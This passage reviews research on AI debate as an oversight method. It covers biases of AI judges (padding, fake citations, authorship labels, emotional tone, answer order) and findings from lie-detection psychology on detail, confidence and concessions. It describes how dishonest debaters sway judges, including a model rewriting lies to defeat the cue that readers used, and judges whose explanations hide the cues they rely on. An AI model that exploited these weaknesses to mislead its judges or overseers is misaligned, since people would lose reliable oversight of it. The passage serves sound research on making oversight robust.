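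The researchers concluded that the judge favored longer arguments even when they were worse. The tournament results support a weaker conclusion, because a debater with 300 words can also fit in more evidence, so the longer arguments may have been better. The ratings also average debates in which a model defended the correct answer with those in which it defended the wrong one, so they would have risen even if length had helped honest debaters more than dishonest ones.

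The same judges gave weight to quotes that the software had marked as unverified, although their instructions told them not to. Khan and colleagues measured this by editing finished debates on 150 questions. Without changing the words, they marked one side's verified quotes as unverified or removed the marks. With the original instructions, accuracy hardly changed whichever side they edited, so the judge was ignoring the marks. They then wrote stricter instructions that explained the marks in detail and reminded the judge about them as it reasoned. With these, accuracy was high when the dishonest side's quotes were marked as unverified and low when the honest side's were.

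The judge had learned to rely on the mark showing whether a quote was verified, and did so even when the mark was wrong. This is sensible in an ordinary debate, since an unverified quote is often invented. But the software only looks for an exact match, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so an honest debater who gets one word wrong receives the same mark as a dishonest one who makes up a whole passage.

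### Quotes without arguments

Khan and colleagues also ran debates in which GPT-4-Turbo debaters could use only quotes, only arguments, or both. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The order was the same in consultancy.

Debaters who argue without quotes can describe a story that does not exist, and the judge cannot check. Quotes come from the real text, which usually favors the correct answer. Adding arguments to the quotes made this judge less accurate than quotes alone, because a dishonest debater can explain away an awkward passage or misrepresent a harmless one. The researchers kept the arguments anyway because people find debates made only of quotes unnatural to read.

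These results show that quotes work as evidence, but not that judges use the number of quotes as a cue. The AI judge may have read the quotes or merely counted them, and the same is true of the human judges who said they relied on quotes. Debaters with no arguments to write may also have quoted more. Replacing one side's quotes with the same number of genuine but irrelevant passages could separate these explanations. That side should then win less often if the judge reads the quotes, but not if it only counts them.

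### Length in newer tests

In most newer research on AI judges, the judges compare two chatbot answers. This is simpler than judging a debate because neither answer responds to the other, but the research covers far more judges, including recent ones.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges, all released between 2024 and early 2026, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a standard set of 2,391 comparisons, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They concluded that verbosity bias had become a minor problem, at least with the one set of instructions they used.

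A correlation near zero can also result from two opposite habits that cancel out. A judge may reward extra words that complete an answer and punish extra words that pad it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the two by padding some answers and cutting others short. Gemini and Llama judges favored the padded answers, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. Claude leaned slightly toward the shorter answer, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was close to neutral, at −0.04. When a complete answer was compared with a shorter, cut-off one, all the judges preferred the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. Because judges differ on padding, two developers using different judges could train debaters with opposite habits.

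The most recent test found that leading models now penalize padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five from 2026. Each judge compared a better answer with a worse one, then compared them again after the researchers changed one of them. The researchers also sent each unchanged prompt twice, to subtract the verdicts that would have changed anyway. They counted a judge as biased only if it clearly reacted wrongly to more than 5 prompts in 100.

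All five 2026 judges were biased against a better answer when it was padded, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. Every judge was instructed to ignore length, so the newer judges were not following their instructions. Disliking padding is reasonable when the task is to pick the clearer answer. In a debate, however, the judge has to decide which answer is true, and repetition doesn't make an honest debater's answer false.

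The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer on math and science questions, before and after the answers were edited. The second number is the average across three kinds of edit: padding the worse answer, padding the better one, and rewriting either one in an emotional tone.

| Judge | Original answers | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 87% |
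| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 81% |

The 2026 judges lost between 12 and 17 percentage points, at least as much as GPT-4o did. But both answers to each question were correct, and the worse one was only less clear and coherent. The figures therefore measure how easily presentation changes a judge's preference between two correct answers, not how often it makes a judge accept a false one.

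Length can also make an argument harder to judge without making it more attractive. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared AI models' rankings of arguments in real online debates with those of a formal method based on how arguments support and attack each other. With plain instructions, the models did best on short arguments and struggled with long ones. Giving them worked examples and having them reason step by step mostly removed the difference.

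### Citations, labels and tone

Lukassen and colleagues also attached invented citations to answers. Earlier research had found that AI judges give more credit to an answer with a citation, even a fake one. The 2026 judges reacted to these citations at least as much as the 2024 judges did, and adding one to the better answer often made it lose.

The clearest figures come from eight "typed decision models," which return a probability for each option and write no explanation. Such models could become common as judges in training, because a typical language-model judge from 2026 costs 37 times as much to run. With no citations, a typical decision model chose the better answer 66% of the time. A fake citation on the worse answer raised this to 81%, and a fake citation on the better answer lowered it to 41%. Both changes occurred because the models voted against whichever side had the citation,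 not because their judgment of the answers improved or worsened.

Some of the citations were implausible, so a judge may have been right to discount them. Testing with real sources would show whether these models penalize only fake citations or citations in general. In a debate with verified quotes, a judge that penalizes citations in general would mark down the honest side for providing evidence.

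Labels saying who wrote an answer also influence verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) told GPT-4o and Gemini that one of two answers came from a person and the other from an AI model, then swapped the labels. In a test on creative writing, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 16 percentage points, and how often Gemini did by 22. The shift toward the human label is half of that, or 8 and 11 points, which is close to the 8.6-point effect of manipulated presentation on human judges in Liu and colleagues' study. The two models most favored answers attributed to experts, followed by people in general, AI models, and unknown authors.

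In their written explanations, the judges attributed their choices to clarity, fluency or completeness and never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found the same order of trust in a larger set of models, which also almost never mentioned the labels. Two models acknowledged labels that gave an answer's date, but swapping those labels still changed their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points. An AI judge's explanations are therefore a poor guide to which cues it relies on, and a judge that names a cue may still follow it.

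Emotional tone had the largest effect on the decision models. Lukassen and colleagues reused answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful for an earlier set of bias tests. When the better answer had such a tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were similarly vulnerable, and no less so than the 2024 models.

Lost clarity may explain part of this effect, because an angry or mournful explanation of a math problem is also harder to follow. Some of the rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that the rewriting sometimes damaged the answer itself. Asking people to judge the same rewrites would help test this.

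The evidence on confident wording is weaker because none of these tests changes only how sure an answer sounds. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B, judging claims about COVID-19 and climate, became much less accurate when a consultant confidently argued for the wrong answer. A weak consultant swayed Qwen as much as a strong one, so the quality of the argument seems to have had little effect on its verdicts. Both judges were swayed less in debates, where an opponent contradicted the confident speaker. But the consultants also gave full arguments, and those may have swayed the judges rather than the confident wording.

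*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) comes closer by comparing a neutral explanation of the true answer with a "confident, emotive" case for a false one, at lengths from 30 to 300 words. But the false answer always gets the confident voice, so a judge that picks it could be responding to the confidence, the emotion or a believable falsehood. Giving the true answer the confident voice in half of the trials, as Liu and colleagues did with their manipulations, would solve this.

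A cue can affect training even when it does not change who wins. In several of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, including those on tone and citations, the cue moved a typical decision model's probability by more than 10 percentage points on about a fifth of the prompts without changing its verdict. If developers use that probability as the reward, debaters will get a higher reward for showing the cue in debates where it does not change the outcome.

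### Judges that do not check the argument

An AI judge is less easily swayed by cues such as length, quotes and confident wording if it works through the arguments. Three experiments from 2026 examined whether judges do this and what happens when they do it badly.

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, adding a model to critique another model's solution raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge recognizes correct solutions and how well it recognizes wrong ones. In the other two pairings, the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

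The judges in those two pairings were the small models gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B. gpt-oss-20B had tested the solution itself in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but only 31% in debate. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. The judges in the three successful pairings tested the solution at least 88% of the time in both formats.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a debate in which the judge, gpt-oss-20B, had all the information it needed. The program under debate gave the right output for every whole number from 1 upward but failed at 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of test cases that showed the program handling 0 as a special case. The program had no such special case and printed 4 for 0. The judge rejected the critic's objection with high confidence. Its table looked like careful checking, so a researcher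 who skimmed the explanation would probably have believed it.

In a successful debate, the critic pointed out that a program accepted impossible requests. Its example had three points and a total of 3, when the smallest possible total was 5. The judge had approved the program when it had no critic to help, after retracing the examples supplied with the problem. After seeing the critic's example, the judge worked out the minimum itself and rejected the program.

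In the small judges' pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, so even a careful judge would have had little to gain. The small judges may have failed for this reason or because they did not check the critic's objections, and five pairings are too few to separate the two causes. In the successful pairings, the judges' final accuracy was within 3 points of the critic's, so they may have been checking the objections or simply adopting the opinion of a better-informed model.

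Another 2026 experiment gave judges a way to check facts. The debates were about three invented worlds, which the debaters could read about but the judge could not. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B argued over 106 questions, with three debates per question. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, could ask a separate model whether the text supported a statement. That model was supposed to answer "yes," "no" or "not addressed."

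| Facts the judge could check | Errors by the 70B judge | Errors by the 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Checking two facts raised the error rate by 7.5 percentage points for both judges. The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had got right without checking but wrong with it. About 80% of the small judge's new mistakes began with a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest side. Once the checker confirmed the statement, the judge decided that the dishonest side's whole case was stronger. Verified quotes can sway a judge in a similar way.

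For the larger judge, about 60% of the new mistakes began with a bad answer from the checker. One judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute." The text said the government had paid but didn't mention any dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed." The checker answered "no," and the judge held this against the honest side. A better checker would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would not stop a judge from judging everything else by one checked statement. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no errors in 39 debates, though that is too few debates to rule out an error rate of several percent.

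Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges on the same claims about little-known technologies. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | .068 |
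| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | < .01 |

Debate clearly helped people and GPT-5.2, and it clearly harmed Gemma-3-4B, a small open model whose accuracy fell from fairly high to about chance. The comparison favors the human judges because they began below 50% accuracy and had far more room to improve. Most of the AI judges already knew the answers, so debate could do little except lead them to wrong ones.

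The researchers made AI judges start out wrong by instructing them to hold a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised these judges' accuracy from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but lowered it from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are hard to compare with a person changing their mind, because a model that keeps a belief it was instructed to hold may be following its instructions rather than resisting the argument.

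### What the fixes leave open

Word limits are the simplest protection against verbosity bias. Khan and colleagues asked for 100 words, generated three candidates for each speech, and discarded any outside the range of 70 to 150 words. If too few were left, they truncated the long ones. One side could still write twice as much as the other within these limits. GPT-4-Turbo usually stayed near 100 words, while Claude 2.1 varied more, so their speeches still differed somewhat in length when they debated each other. Limits also don't control content, and debaters trained under them may replace padding with some other cue that sways judges.

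To correct for a judge's habit of favoring whichever answer comes first or second, researchers have it read each debate twice, with the two sides swapped, and average the results. Norman and colleagues found that this habit varied widely in 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer almost exactly half the time, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from half. Among the newest language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for the two 2024 models. But it changed up to 24 in 100 for the decision models, some of which are built on the same new language models.

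Averaging over both orders removes this bias, but it takes twice as many judgments and doesn't help the judge identify which side is right. If a judge votes for the first speaker in both orders, the result is a tie. In *Judging the Judges*, judging both orders lowered accuracy on deliberately misleading comparisons by 7.5 points for Gemini Pro, 11.1 for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Llama. This may be because conflicting verdicts became ties where a single reading would sometimes have been right.

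Swapping is also harder in a debate than in a comparison of two answers. Khan and colleagues could swap the debaters' speeches only because both sides wrote at the same time and never used each other's names or the letters of the answers. If the second debater replies to the first, the debate makes no sense with their speeches swapped, so the researchers have to run it again.

Quote verification stops debaters from inventing passages, but they can still choose a misleading one, leave out the next sentence, or surround a genuine quote with false claims. It also requires a trusted text to search. Khan and colleagues suggest using experimental data for debates about physics and simulators for debates about mathematics, but a judge would still have to decide whether the data support the conclusion.

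Giving a judge something to use is more dependable than telling it what to ignore. The stricter instructions made GPT-4-Turbo take the marks on quotes into account. Lukassen and colleagues told judges to disregard length and order, but the newest language models still penalized padding and every decision model still reacted to order.

Asking the same judge several times helps when its mistakes are random. Khan and colleagues found that taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised accuracy in debate by 4 percentage points, and further votes added nothing. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy slightly. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge Norman and colleagues tested, with a reliability of 0.992, but it also had the strongest preference for one position, and more votes would only repeat that preference.

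A panel of different models seems more promising, but its members can share a weakness. Lukassen and colleagues found that prompts that changed the decision models' verdicts nearly always changed the 2026 language models' verdicts too, with a correlation of 0.95. Carro and colleagues found that voting after a debate did not significantly improve AI panels, and that seven judges did no better than three.

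Letting the judges discuss the debate had mixed results. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges often gave in to the majority, and those who were right changed their answer more often than those who were wrong (26% compared with 18% in panels of three). Requiring the panel to agree made it less accurate. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas from 58% to 64%. In those panels, outnumbered judges who were wrong changed their answer more often than those who were right.

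## Confidence, detail, concessions and tone in research on lying and testimony

Debate experiments have varied how long speeches are and how quotes are marked, but they have rarely changed only how confident, specific, polite or willing to concede a debater is. Psychologists have studied all four cues outside debate, mostly by comparing people who lie with people who tell the truth.

### How well people detect lies

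*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

A debate judge cannot believe both sides, so this truth bias should matter less in a debate than in a consultancy, where the judge hears only one expert and can simply trust it.

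Judges of written debates also can't see or hear the debaters, but this probably doesn't make them much less accurate. Bond and DePaulo found that people judged transcripts about as accurately as recordings with sound, and more accurately than silent video. In *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), 246 people judged true and invented accounts of bad experiences from a transcript, an audio recording or a video. Accuracy was between 47% and 50% in all three formats.

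One reason for these poor results is that liars behave much like everyone else. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined studies of 158 cues from 120 samples of people and found that most cues had no reliable connection to lying. Psychologists usually express such differences as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The median *d* for 88 of the cues was only 0.10. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) translates this into a 96% overlap between liars and truth tellers.

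Some of the cues that DePaulo and colleagues reviewed resemble those in debates. The last column of the table converts each *d* into the accuracy of a judge who compares one liar with one truth teller and uses only that cue. If scores on the cue are normally distributed and the two people behave independently, this accuracy is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| What liars did, compared with truth tellers | Samples | *d* | Accuracy using this cue alone |
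|---|---|---|---|
| Gave fewer details | 24 | 0.30 | 58% |
| Sounded less certain | 10 | 0.30 | 58% |
| Corrected themselves less often | 5 | 0.29 | 58% |
| Admitted less often that they could not remember | 5 | 0.42 | 62% |
| Seemed less cooperative | 3 | 0.66 | 68% |
| Made more negative remarks and complaints | 9 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Gave slightly shorter answers | 49 | 0.03 | 51% |

The two largest effects come from only five and three samples. Timothy Luke's simulations in *Lessons from Pinocchio* (2019) showed that even useless cues can appear to have large effects when studies are small and journals prefer positive results. Luke concluded that many published effects may be greatly inflated and that researchers cannot tell from the literature which are real. In *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (2024), Lob, Chakir and colleagues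 interpret the simulations as casting doubt on every cue except detail. They add that detail is the only cue they know of that is supported by independent, preregistered replications, and that about 70% of the experts Luke surveyed agreed on it.

*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) used the lens model to test whether people detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong cues or because the cues themselves are weak. It found that the cues people rely on closely match those that distinguish liars from truth tellers (high *G*), but that these cues are weak (low *R*ₑ). Better judges could therefore gain only a little unless liars and truth tellers behaved more differently.

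When asked which cues distinguish lies from truth, however, people are often wrong. Bogaard and colleagues asked about 17 verbal cues, ten of which earlier research had linked to lying or honesty. As a group, participants recognized only two of the ten, coherence and inconsistencies. They split almost evenly on detail, with 35% saying that liars give less and 37% saying they give more. 60% thought liars correct themselves more often, when truth-tellers actually do. People seem to weigh cues better than they can describe them, which is another reason to doubt debate judges' written explanations of their verdicts.

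These averages come from people who usually lied about what they had done, seen or felt. DePaulo and colleagues found stronger cues when liars were hiding wrongdoing or badly wanted to succeed. A debater with the wrong answer is trying to win but has no wrongdoing to hide, because the experimenters assigned that answer and the judge knows one side must have it. Bond and DePaulo found that people motivated to be believed look more deceptive, even when honest. This should affect both sides of a debate, so nervous or strained writing may show only that the debater is trying hard.

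### Judging by detail alone

If most cues are weak, judges might do better to ignore all but the best one. Verschuere and colleagues tested this in nine studies, with detail as the cue. They defined detail as how fully a message describes people, places, actions, objects, events and their timing.

In two of the studies, a total of 338 people read short handwritten alibis by students. Some students had truthfully described their previous 15 minutes on campus, while others had lied about that time after acting out the theft of an exam. Some readers rated how truthful each alibi was. Others rated only how detailed it was and did not know that the study was about lying. When an honest alibi was compared with a false one, the honest alibi had the higher average rating for detail 71% to 72% of the time and the higher average rating for truthfulness 53% to 61% of the time.

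The researchers also used a cutoff chosen in one study to classify the alibis in the other. Detail ratings classified 65% to 67% of them correctly, and direct ratings only 50% to 52%. The method still worked when readers had been told that some statements were lies. In another study, four interviewers questioned 44 people and believed anyone they rated at least six out of ten for detail. They were right 79% of the time, though 44 interviews leave a wide margin of error.

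People judged statements less accurately when they rated more cues. In the last two studies, some participants rated only detail before deciding whether a statement was true, while others also rated emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting. In the study of 146 people, those who rated only detail were right 58.9% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the others. In the study of 405 people, the figures were 66.4% and 59.1%. A checklist that asks a debate judge to rate six aspects of each speech could also reduce accuracy, unless it tells the judge how to weigh the ratings.

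This work seems to conflict with Hartwig and Bond's conclusion that people already use about the right cues because the alibis were an unusually favorable case for using detail. The honest students had just done something ordinary that they could describe step by step. Hartwig and Bond's conclusion covers the whole range of lie detection research, in which detail distinguishes liars only modestly.

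In a study of 109 people, Lob and colleagues replicated the finding that judging by detail improves accuracy. Participants told to use detail were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for those given no guidance. Whether participants read the statements or watched them on video made no clear difference.

In the second study by Lob and colleagues, 88 students watched videos of people lying or telling the truth. When truth tellers and liars made about the same amount of eye contact, judging by detail gave 83.5% accuracy, compared with 57.1% without guidance. In another set of videos, the liars looked at the interviewer and the truth tellers looked away. There the advantage almost disappeared, with 59.5% accuracy for detail and 56.8% without guidance. Lob and colleagues attribute this to the misleading eye contact, which the students had not been told to consider.

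But the original interviewers had also rated the truth tellers four points higher than the liars for detail in the first set and only two points higher in the second. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from this weaker cue and not from distraction. If distraction is the cause, telling a debate judge to look only at specific details may not stop a confident tone from influencing how detailed a speech seems.

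In a larger test, reported in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) asked 981 people to judge ten stories each from a set of 505 taken from a public collection. Some writers described a real event from the past six months, and others invented a story from a short summary of someone else's event. Direct judgments of truthfulness were no better than chance. Detail ratings did slightly better, with a true story scoring above an invented one in 58% of pairs.

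Kleinberg and colleagues compare their effect, a *d* of 0.30, with 0.97 in one of the original studies, but the two figures are on different scales. The 0.97 describes how consistently judges rated truths higher than lies, while the 0.30 describes how far apart the ratings of true and false stories were. Comparing truths and lies in pairs is fairer, and by that measure accuracy fell from about 71% in the original study to 58%. Some of the remaining gap may come from averaging over fewer judges, since each story had about three and each alibi in the original study had between 10 and 16.

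### When the liar knows what judges look for

Kleinberg and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the invented stories. In one version, they told the model that readers would take detail as a sign of truth. A new group of people judged these stories alongside the unaltered true ones. The rewritten lies averaged 6.93 out of ten for detail and the true stories 6.87, so judging by detail was no better than guessing.

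The rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning and averaged 242 words, about a third shorter than the true stories. The model had made them seem as detailed as the longer true stories, so judges were not relying on word count alone.

When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the same lies to fool a simple word-counting program instead, people could still tell the stories apart, and the true story scored higher in 61% of pairs. Fluent rewriting was not enough to defeat the cue. The rewriting had to target the cue readers were using, and a debater trained on verdicts can learn that cue from which speeches win.

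Honest writers in this experiment had no help from GPT-4o. In an AI debate, the honest side could add detail too, so the dishonest side might not catch up. But the judge would then have to choose between two detailed speeches, and the reason truth tellers usually give more detail may not apply.

That reason comes from a theory of memory described in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* (Nahari and Nisin, 2019). According to the theory, real events leave memories of places, times and sensations, whereas invented events have to come from thought or imagination. In debates about stories, both debaters can read the text, so the dishonest debater can describe an event in the story, such as Pashkov's meeting with the Cubans, as vividly as the honest one can. The dishonest debater lacks only details that support the wrong answer.

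In *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, people who thought they lied well said they embedded lies in true information. They were also more likely than poor liars to say they gave details nobody could check.

Preparation can even make lies more detailed than true statements. *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, a study of lies about people's intentions, found that false statements contained more details about places than true ones when human coders counted the details. One explanation is that liars expect factual questions and prepare too much detail. Debaters also know the question in advance, and a dishonest one has good reason to prepare.

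### Details that someone can check

The verifiability approach tries to avoid this problem by counting only details that an investigator could check, such as a named companion, a card payment or an appearance on security footage. Its developers reasoned that liars want to seem helpful but fear being checked, so they give plenty of details that can't be verified. When Verschuere and colleagues asked people to rate alibis only by how checkable they were, 69% to 70% of the resulting classifications were correct.

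In 2014, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher tested whether checking statements for verifiable details still exposes liars who know about the method. They collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not, and told half of each group beforehand that investigators would check how verifiable their statements were. The warning led truth tellers, but not liars, to add checkable details, which made lies easier to detect.

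This is the opposite of what happened when Kleinberg and colleagues revealed the detail rule to GPT-4o. In their experiment, nobody would check the statements, so adding detail to a lie carried no risk. But the mock criminals wrote their own statements and had to commit to facts that could expose them. A language model might be less cautious and invent a witness, a lie that would succeed only until somebody tried to call the witness.

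Kleinberg and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4-Turbo added only details that could not be checked. Judges who rated detail could no longer tell truths from lies. They had not been told to consider whether the details could be checked, so the result shows a weakness of counting every detail, not of the verifiability approach.

In a debate, the opponent and the quote-checking software can check details, so a judge could tell both sides in advance that only checkable details count. This should help the honest side whenever the text contains strong evidence for the correct answer, but a dishonest side can still offer true, checkable details that are irrelevant, as it did in the debates about invented worlds. The alibi studies do not cover that tactic, because a checkable detail about where someone was usually bears directly on whether they are lying.

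Written debate also removes one practical objection to counting details. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* argues that total detail seems to be the best verbal cue but is unsuitable for real interviews, partly because counting details usually requires a transcript. A debate judge already has a transcript, and software could do the counting. Someone would still have to decide which details matter to the question.

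### Confident speakers and confident mistakes

Liars sound less certain than truth tellers on average, but people may trust confidence more than that small difference justifies. Price and Stone (2004) used the term "confidence heuristic" for taking confidence as a sign of knowledge. They showed people two imaginary financial advisers' forecasts of which stocks would rise, along with the actual results. The advisers were equally good at telling winners from losers, but one gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more.

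Trusting the more confident speaker works well when people want the same thing. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) gave pairs of participants a shared task, such as identifying a face, with a cash reward, but gave only one partner strong information. In three experiments, the better-informed partner tended to be more confident and to persuade the other. The effect was about as large when partners typed to each other as when they met in person, so people can convey confidence through wording alone.

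Those partners had no reason to bluff, because both earned money only if they found the right answer. Debaters have opposing interests. The experiments support the idea that sincere people are more confident when they know more, but cannot show that this holds when one side benefits from hiding its doubts.

Research on eyewitnesses has a similar limit when applied to debates. Wixted and Wells concluded in 2017 that a witness's confidence at the first identification is a good sign of accuracy if the police run the lineup properly. Confidence expressed later, such as in court, is much less reliable because what witnesses hear in the meantime can make them surer. Most eyewitnesses are sincere, and their confidence is most useful before anyone has encouraged them. Debaters differ because they are assigned a side before they write anything.

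An opponent could make bluffing risky by exposing mistakes. In two experiments reported in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people read testimony from witnesses who were either sure or unsure of a detail. Before any mistake was revealed, people found the confident witness more credible. When the detail turned out to be wrong, the confident witness lost more credibility than the unsure one and could end up less credible. People apparently considered whether the witnesses knew the limits of their own knowledge.

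Confident advisers lose credibility for a mistake only if someone discovers it. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that people gave confident but inaccurate advisers low ratings after learning about their mistakes. When information about accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in buying a confident adviser's record, which made them less likely to discover mistakes.

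In a debate, the opponent checks a debater's claims for the judge. If the opponent uses a quote to prove a claim false, a debater who was certain of it should lose more credibility than one who hedged. If the dispute is about how to interpret a passage, the judge may never learn who was wrong, and confidence can still persuade. An honest debater who has the right answer but confidently misreports a minor fact could also lose more credibility than an opponent who has the wrong answer and hedges every claim.

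A judge could use these findings by noticing where each debater is confident. A debater who is certain about a quoted fact but tentative about an inference looks better calibrated than one who is certain about both. This pattern is harder to assess than general confidence, and a dishonest debater could imitate it, but only by admitting some doubt about the weak parts of the case.

### Admitting a weakness

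Research on concessions covers several acts, including correcting a mistake unprompted, raising the other side's argument before the opponent does, and admitting a mistake after someone points it out.

In DePaulo and colleagues' review, truth tellers corrected themselves and admitted gaps in memory more often than liars did. These effects are uncertain because each rests on five samples. Even if they are real, people could easily misread the behaviors, since 60% of Bogaard and colleagues' participants associated corrections with lying. A debater who writes "I had the order wrong, the sale came first" may be showing a valid sign of honesty that makes the judge more suspicious.

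Corrections may be a weaker sign of honesty in a written debate than in spoken testimony. People talking from memory correct themselves as they go, but a debater can edit a speech before anyone sees it. The judge then sees only corrections to earlier speeches, which an honest debater may make only after the opponent has noticed the problem.

Mike Allen in 1991 and Daniel O'Keefe in 1999 each combined experiments comparing one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which mention the opposing argument. Both found that the effect depends on whether the speaker refutes that argument. In O'Keefe's review of 107 comparisons, *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, two-sided messages that refuted the opposing argument were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of about 0.08. Two-sided messages that didn't refute it were less persuasive, with a correlation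 of about −0.05. Refuting the argument also made the speaker seem more credible.

These effects are small. If a message persuaded half of its audience overall, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that the two-sided version persuaded about 54% of the people who saw it and the one-sided version about 46%. The experiments measure what persuades people, not whether honest speakers are more likely to use two-sided messages. Dishonest debaters can also raise and refute an objection, perhaps after choosing a weak version of it.

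In most of these experiments, nobody replied to the speaker. A debate judge will probably hear the opposing argument whether or not the speaker raises it, which should strengthen the case for raising it first. Lumsdaine and Janis found evidence for this in 1953, using radio programs about how soon the Soviet Union could produce many atomic bombs. One-sided and two-sided programs changed opinions about equally at first. After listeners heard a program arguing the opposite, the two-sided program kept most of its effect and the one-sided program lost almost all of it.

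Experiments with mock juries come closer to debate. Lawyers sometimes reveal damaging facts about their own client before the other side can, a tactic called stealing thunder, and this usually reduces the damage. *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors it had been used on them. The same reply would presumably also work against a sincere admission, because the jurors learned only that the lawyer had a motive for admitting the fact.

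The effect of the third kind of concession, admitting a mistake after an accusation, depends on what people infer about the speaker from the mistake. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) found that apologizing restored more trust than denying when the accusation concerned competence, but less when it concerned integrity. This may be because people infer more about someone's character from one dishonest act than about their ability from one error.

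In "Jupiter's Joke," the honest debater apologized for a mistake of competence, but the judge treated it as one of integrity. A debate judge may suspect dishonesty sooner than carelessness because they know one side has to defend a wrong answer. Denying the mistake would have been risky too, since the opponent had the text. In the same experiments, when later evidence proved guilt, people who had denied it regained less trust than those who had apologized.

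None of these studies covers a debater who gives up the entire answer, as AI debaters on the dishonest side often did.

### Polite and aggressive speakers

The figures on cooperation and complaints suggest that liars are slightly less pleasant than truth tellers. The evidence is weak because the cooperation figure is based on only three samples. It also comes mainly from interviews, where a liar may be trying to end the conversation. But a dishonest debater benefits from the judge's attention and can answer every question as readily as an honest one.

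Tone affects belief, whether or not it indicates honesty. König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot Topics in Science Communication*, showed people a scientific debate in which one speaker was introduced as either a scientist or a lobbyist and used either neutral or aggressive language. People found the aggressive speaker less trustworthy and the information less credible. Calling the speaker a lobbyist, an obvious conflict of interest, reduced trust in the speaker but did not make the information less credible.

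A rude debater may therefore lose votes for reasons unrelated to the answer. Judges can also find it hard to tell aggression from disagreement, because a debater has to say that the opponent is wrong, and sometimes lying, whereas a consultant can stay pleasant throughout. If judges penalize blunt accusations, honest debaters may hesitate to make them, which would weaken the main check on false claims.

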